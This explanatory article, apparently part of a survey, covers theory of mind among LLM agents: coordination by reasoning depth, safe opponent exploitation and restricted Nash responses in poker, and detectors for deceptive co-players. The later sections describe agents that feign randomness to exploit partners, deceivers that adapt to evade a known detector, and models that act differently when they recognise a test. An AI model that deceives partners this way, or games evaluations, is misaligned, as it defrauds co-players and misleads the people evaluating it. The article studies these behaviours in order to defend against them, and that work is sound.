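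*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs with agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. In its matrix game, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ. In one version, each agent sees only its partner's last choice. When both make the same choice, an order-0 agent switches in the next round. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. As a result, two order-0 agents keep switching together, and two order-1 agents keep waiting for each other to switch.

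The other tasks were two grids, where agents had to reach their targets without blocking each other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. Time limits were 30 steps for the grids and 100 for the kitchen, and a failure counted as the full limit. The averages over 30 runs were as follows, with ranges where the result depended on which agent had which role:

| Orders | Points, last choice visible | Points, past totals visible | Grid 1, steps | Grid 2, steps | Kitchen, steps |
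|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 28–30 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

Matched pairs, whose theory-of-mind orders differ by one, earned all 75 points, while mismatched pairs averaged between 0 and 22. The researchers started every matrix game with a clash, which widened the gap. Random first choices would have avoided a clash about half the time, and agents tended to stick with a combination that worked.

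The results also don't show that partners need similar orders of theory of mind. An order-3 driver would go right and safely pass an order-0 driver, although they are three orders apart. With two options, drivers pass safely when one's order is odd and the other's is even. Mu and colleagues tested only orders 0 to 2, where this rule and theirs give the same answer.

### An agent that adapts its depth

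Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates a partner of each theory-of-mind order from 0 to 2 instead of assuming that it knows its partner's order. It treats these simulations as three experts that predict the partner's next move. After each move, it checks which experts were right, then chooses the action that fits the prediction it has selected.

They tried two ways of choosing an expert. Follow-the-leader trusts the one with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge picks one at random in proportion to its weight, which starts at 1 and changes after each move:

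new weight = old weight × exp(−loss),

where the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If only the order-1 expert predicts the first move correctly, the other two weights fall to 0.37, and the agent will trust the order-1 expert with probability 0.58 next time. A second move with the same result raises this to 0.79.

In the kitchen, the first useful evidence came when both agents wanted the same position near the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move there anyway, while an order-1 partner waited. The adaptive agent then learned to give way to the first partner and go ahead of the second. Across the matrix game and the harder grid, it did well with every partner except, in one version, itself:

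| Partner | Points, follow-the-leader | Points, Hedge | Grid 2 steps, follow-the-leader | Grid 2 steps, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73 | 7–8 | 8–9 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70 | 9–11 | 10 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 72–73 | 7–9 | 8–9 |
| A copy of itself | 0 | 64–68 | 27 | 9 |

Two follow-the-leader agents make the same guess and correct it in the same way, so they keep clashing. Hedge breaks the pattern because its choices are partly random.

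In the matrix game, tossing a coin would do nearly as well as the adaptive agent. An agent that tosses a coin after each clash and repeats its choice after each success loses one round on average, so it earns about 70 points. This works with another coin-tosser or with a partner of any order that keeps to a successful choice. The adaptive agent scores at most 5 points more than the coin-tosser, and two Hedge agents score slightly less than two coin-tossers.

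Its advantage is also limited in the kitchen. When Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agents there, the two adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, while the fixed-order agents averaged 56 to 65. But an agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, without explicit theory of mind, also averaged 49.

### When does depth have to match?

Depth mattered so much in these games because they had tied solutions. One agent choosing A and the other B is as good as the reverse, so neither agent can work out from the payoffs which to choose. If one arrangement had a higher payoff, an order-0 agent would play its part in it, an order-1 agent would expect this and play the other part, and so on, so agents of every order would agree on that arrangement.

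Adding options also weakens the effect, because more combinations of choices succeed. In a version with three options, where agents still had to choose differently, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. Two agents choosing at random would earn 50. But Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the third option.

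Competitive games require a different kind of match between players' orders. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans (2025)* describes a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Order-0 players average 50, so an order-1 player guesses 33, an order-2 player 22 and an order-3 player 15. A player in this game benefits from being one step ahead of the others but not from being one step behind, whereas on the narrow road either position avoids a collision.

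Reasoning too deeply about others can still waste effort. *Not Yet (2026)* reports on tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. Reasoning to the necessary depth helped, but strategies with deeper or shallower reasoning had no clear advantage over primitive ones.

An agent that matches its partner's depth also assumes that the partner's order is stable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against programs of orders 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 adapted to all three and outscored people against each. People adapted well only to the simplest program, and a DeepSeek model did badly against the deepest one. But each GPT-5 player faced only one program, while people faced all three in turn, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5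 would notice a partner changing depth during a game.

A prompt can also change how a model reasons. In another of Sohail and colleagues' games, GPT-4.1 almost always made the same choice until they told it to predict its opponent before choosing. Its play then best fitted a model of a player who considers how their own choices influence the opponent.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games (2026)* reports, in contrast, that its agents kept the same reasoning depth throughout a repeated game and did not revise their beliefs about others. Assuming a fixed depth may therefore be reasonable for some models in some games, but a developer would need to test that assumption for the partner and task at hand. If both agents adapt, each may adjust to a depth that the other has just abandoned.

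A shared convention removes the problem. If both drivers keep to their own left, they pass safely without considering each other's reasoning. *When Collaboration Falters* makes a similar point about honesty: someone who follows a rule to tell the truth may make the same choice as someone who calculates the long-term consequences of a lie. Both drivers must know the rule, though, and agents differ in how well they coordinate. In *Beyond Sally-Anne (2026)*, the strongest model coordinated on the expected option nearly every time, even when players had different information, but other models did so only about 20% to 30% of the time.

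A message such as "I'll take the left" works if only one driver sends it or the other agrees to respond. If both send it at the same moment, they still have the same problem and need a rule for who goes first.

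## Acting safely when the model of the other may be wrong

An agent often can't tell whether it is reading too little or too much into a co-player's behavior, but it can choose how much to rely on its model of that player. Relying on the model more heavily brings higher rewards if the model is right but risks larger losses if it is wrong.

Suppose an agent's model of its opponent in rock-paper-scissors predicts rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. If the model is right, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. If the model is wrong, the opponent may play scissors every time, and the agent loses 1 point per round. An agent that plays paper a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all three moves gains an average of only 0.05 points per round if the model is right, but loses an average of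 at most 0.2 if it is wrong.

This caution reduces the loss if the model is wrong, but it doesn't make a loss less likely. If the opponent either fits the model or always plays scissors, both plans beat purely random play on average only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. The opponent may also have caused the mistake by playing a lot of rock until the agent came to rely on it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) points out that methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to deception as well as to modelling errors.

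In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its average result can fall at most ε below what the agent could guarantee itself. Random play in rock-paper-scissors guarantees 0, so the cautious plan is 0.2-safe. Ideally, an agent would search all the ε-safe strategies for the one that earns the most against its model. But in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) say this takes too much computation even in moderately large games, and they propose a more practical method.

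### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues consider an agent that has studied a poker program and now faces a new version of it. The agent expects the new version to play 75% of hands exactly as before. To guard against the other 25%, it solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model of the old version with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

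In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted Nash response for p = 0.75 is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Rock protects the agent against scissors, which an opponent would use to beat paper.

| Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a fifth of the time, otherwise random | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
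| Always paper | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The restricted response gives up a third of the possible gain to avoid two thirds of the risk. If the opponent is free in a quarter of the rounds and plays them as well as it can, the agent gains an average of 0.04 points per round, whereas it would lose 0.06 by always playing paper. When p is below two thirds, the restricted response is random play, because the opponent can use its free rounds to cancel the excess of rock.

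Johanson and colleagues proved that no equally safe strategy earns more against the model. They then tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, building a best response and a restricted response to each of seven programs. They chose p so that each restricted response could lose about 100 points per hand in a simplified version of the game, where 1,000 points equal one small bet and a player who always folds loses 750. Results for three of the seven targets, in points per hand, were:

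| Target program | Best response, against target | Best response, against all eight programs | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The eighth program played close to an equilibrium and averaged 56 points. A60 was weak and lost 93 points per hand to this program. It still beat every best response that the researchers had built for a different target, so best responses are evidently brittle.

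Averaged over all seven targets, the restricted responses also earned about 56 points, so a robust response to an arbitrary model was no better than ignoring the opponent. The benefit came from using the right response for the opponent being played. In matches of 1,000 hands, an agent that learned which of four restricted responses worked best earned more than the near-equilibrium program, even against two opponents from outside the original group. When the agent used best responses instead, it did poorly against those two.

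The models behind these strategies typically came from five million observed hands, far more data than an agent gets from meeting a stranger for ten minutes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that restricted responses can fit a model too closely.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some risk from the first round. But Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the average payoff it could have guaranteed itself. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

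The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even when the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "surrender", that lost to the other three. An agent that chose randomly among rock, paper and scissors would gain a point whenever its opponent surrendered. After three surrenders, it could safely play paper for three rounds, because even if the opponent played scissors each time, the agent would only return to 0. Lucky wins don't count as gifts, because the agent cannot expect them to continue.

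In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even on average against random play, so an agent that plays randomly receives no "gifts" from its opponent's mistakes. To exploit even a very predictable opponent, the agent must take some risk.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms require an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst result of whatever strategy the agent started with. This guarantee is weaker, because the agent may still lose as much as its original strategy could have.

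In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) add a final check before the agent acts. Their agent counts a habit as exploitable only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then builds a restricted response, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and uses it only if the loss is within a preset limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but it cannot raise the worst-case loss above that limit.

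The tests used three small games, including Leduc hold'em, a kind of poker played with six cards (*StratFormer*, 2026). Against one opponent, p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Across 24 opponents, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for decisive evidence before exploiting anyone, and every strategy it used stayed within its budget. An agent that used the same model but switched between a full best response and an equilibrium strategy could lose 13.6 times the budget. The check requires going through every possible course of the game, so it would not work for an open-ended negotiation.

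These methods also rely on the game being purely competitive, where the guaranteed result is reasonable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 point per round only by always defecting, so an agent that accepts no risk can never cooperate. An agent that accepts a small risk can earn much more. With a discount factor of 0.9, always defecting guarantees a total of 10 points, while tit-for-tat guarantees 9 and earns 30 with another tit-for-tat player.

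*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to mixed-motive games and to several co-players. The agent assumes that each co-player behaves as modeled with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. This is less pessimistic than assuming that co-players will do whatever harms the agent most, because in mixed-motive games a co-player that pursues its own interests does not necessarily harm the agent.

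### Detecting a co-player that fits no known type

An agent may also notice that its model of another agent has stopped working. Alon and colleagues compare this with ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards needn't understand the parasite's plan to notice that it eats but does no work.

They added a detector to the order-1 receiver in the ultimatum game, which an order-2 sender can deceive by posing as random. Since Bayes' rule alone doesn't expose this sender, the detector adds further tests:

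1. It checks whether the offers are typical of each type the receiver knows. For a random sender, every amount should come up about equally often. For a sender that reacts to refusals, the detector simulates many games, compresses each list of offers with the file-compression program gzip, and compares the results with the actual list. A list with too many repeated offers compresses unusually well.
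2. It checks whether the receiver's total reward is within the range it would expect from each type.
3. It rules out any type that fails either test, and never reconsiders that type.
4. Once it has ruled out every type, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and switches to a fallback policy.

The second test would easily catch the sender in the earlier example, who left the receiver with a total of 1.7. A truly random sender would leave the receiver with a total that low in only about one in 60,000 games.

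The fallback policy depends on the game. In a purely competitive one, the agent uses minimax, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case result. In Alon and colleagues' example, the top row gives the agent 4, 0 or 2 points and the bottom row 4, 0 or −2, depending on the opponent's choice, so minimax selects the top row. An order-2 agent had been playing the bottom row to mislead its order-3 opponent, but the opponent had recognized the deception and was winning 2 points per round. After the detector was triggered, the agent switched to the top row and both players earned 0.

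For mixed-motive games, Alon and colleagues use a grim trigger (lasting retaliation) as the fallback. Minimax would be a poor fit because it gives up the gains from cooperation. Once the detector is set off, the receiver refuses every remaining offer, so neither side gets anything more. This hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can predict it has a reason to avoid setting off the detector.

The researchers let the deceptive sender know exactly how the detector worked. The sender still posed as random, but had to vary its offers and make more generous ones. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. However, a lower ratio does not necessarily leave the receiver better off. Against a sender that needed to keep only 0.1 of the money, some settings barely reduced the receiver's reward, while others cut it by more than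 half.

Strict settings also did badly when the sender really was random. The detector flagged the sender's offers as not random enough, and the receiver refused every later offer. If this happens after four of the twelve rounds, each side loses about 4 points. Alon and colleagues note that such a receiver looks paranoid even though it reasons no more deeply than before. In its basic form, the detector can also go off because a co-player is more generous than expected.

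### Why most alarms may be false

When deception is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 5% of co-players are deceivers, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest co-players. Among 1,000 co-players, it would flag 45 of the 50 deceivers and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, would be correct.

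An agent that retaliates after every alarm will therefore punish about two honest co-players for each deceiver. Suppose an alarm comes in the ultimatum game with eight rounds left, when an honest random sender would have offered 0.5 per round on average and a deceiver 0.1. A receiver that refuses every remaining offer loses about 3 points per alarm on average. This policy is worthwhile only if the threat of refusal gains the receiver more than that through better offers in other games.

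Successful deterrence also makes each alarm less reliable. If it reduces the share of deceivers from 5% to 1%, only 8% of alarms will be right, so nearly everyone the agent punishes will be innocent. But the agent needs to keep the threat to prevent deceivers from returning.

A second test with the same accuracy would flag about 40 deceivers and 10 honest co-players among the 140 already flagged, raising the share of flagged co-players who are deceivers to 81%. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, though an honest co-player with an odd but consistent habit may fail both.

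### Milder replies

Alon and colleagues tested only permanent retaliation, but they acknowledge that it is disproportionate if a co-player made an unusual offer by accident. They suggest having the detector output how well the behaviour fits each type instead of a yes or no. An agent could then match the strength of its reply to the strength of the evidence.

A warning is the cheapest reply. It lets an honest co-player explain itself and gives a deceiver a reason to change course before both sides lose money. Alon and colleagues expect a warning to be enough when the players can communicate, but their model doesn't include communication, so this is untested. A deceiver can ignore the warning if it knows that no further action will follow.

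The receiver loses more by pausing. Under the assumptions above, it loses about 0.37 points on average by refusing a single offer. But a pause also provides evidence about the sender, because one that reacts to refusals may raise its next offer, while a random one will carry on as before. A short pause is a weaker deterrent, because a deceiver that offers 0.1 loses only 0.9 points per refusal.

If the agent can find other partners, it can protect itself by leaving the deceiver, without giving up reward to punish it. The deceiver can then look for another victim, unless the agent reports it. In the ultimatum game, leaving has the same effect as lasting retaliation because the sender has nobody else to play with.

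Asking a person makes sense when the stakes are high and the decision can wait. A person may be able to verify facts that the agent cannot, such as whether a supplier exists. With the detector above, a reviewer would examine about three cases for every deceiver found. That workload would be manageable for large contracts, but not for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases an hour.

An agent should usually start with a response it can reverse, since about two thirds of the alarms in the example are false. Lasting retaliation is easier to justify if deceivers are common, know about the threat, and have repeated the pattern after a warning.

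### Does better theory of mind favour defenders?

Some people hope that better theory of mind would make agents safer overall by helping defenders more than attackers. A defender only has to recognise that something is wrong, while an attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it to the victim. If recognition is the easier task, improving both sides equally should make deception succeed less often.

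Alon and colleagues' detector lends this some support. The receiver limited a deceptive sender that reasoned more deeply than it did, even though it didn't understand the sender's plan. But this is an argument for good detectors rather than better theory of mind, because the receiver's order of theory of mind stayed the same. The sender used its own theory of mind to work out what would set off the detector and stay just within the limits.

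Equal improvements may also leave the defender just as far behind. An order-2 deceiver can fool an order-1 victim, and if both gain one order, the victim still can't model the deceiver. Similarly, investigators in Sarkadi's simulated arms race had to be a level above deceivers to dominate. But the order-4 buyer had few ways left to deceive a sceptical order-3 seller, so in some games the defender may eventually catch up.

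Recognizing deceivers is also harder than it seems, because a defender has to catch them without raising false alarms that drive away a much larger number of honest partners. An attacker can try many victims and needs to deceive only a few.

The view that theory of mind helps both attackers and defenders is therefore better supported, though none of the experiments above settles the question. A direct test would improve the theory of mind of attackers only, defenders only, both or neither, and count lost honest deals as well as successful deceptions. Defenders might still have the advantage for other reasons, such as limits on their losses or independent ways to check claims.

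The Cooperative AI Foundation lists theory of mind, resistance to exploitation, and the ability to judge who is trustworthy as separate properties to test. An agent could predict its co-players well without tending to protect itself.

### Training and testing with varied co-players

Training with many kinds of co-player makes an agent less likely to meet one its model doesn't cover. It can also give the agent a reason to adapt, as it did in Weis and colleagues' experiment. But accepting a wider range of types gives deceivers more types to imitate.

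The training group should therefore include honest co-players that behave oddly, deceivers that imitate them, and deceivers that know how the agent detects deception, so that the agent has to learn which differences matter. Developers should also reserve some kinds of co-player for testing only, as Johanson and colleagues did with their two outside poker programs.

The share of deceivers in the test strongly affects how good a detector looks. With the same 90% and 10% rates as before, the results would be:

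| Deceivers among co-players | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

If only 5% of an agent's co-players are deceptive, most of its warnings of deception could be false, even if its warnings were highly reliable in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive co-players. Developers should therefore test agents in populations with different shares of deceivers, and measure gains from honest partners separately from losses to dishonest ones.

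Even a realistic mixture may give misleading results if the test is a familiar game. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the classic games probably appear in language models' training data, that small changes in wording can alter the models' choices, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent may also appear cooperative because it lacks the strategic skill to exploit others. The foundation suggests measuring individual properties across many tasks and using simulated groups to check whether those properties predict the outcomes when agents interact.

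Such simulations need to run long enough for a patient deceiver to act. Alon and colleagues point out that a co-player that is kinder than expected may be generous or may be preparing a last-minute betrayal, so some test partners should behave honestly until the final rounds and then betray the agent.
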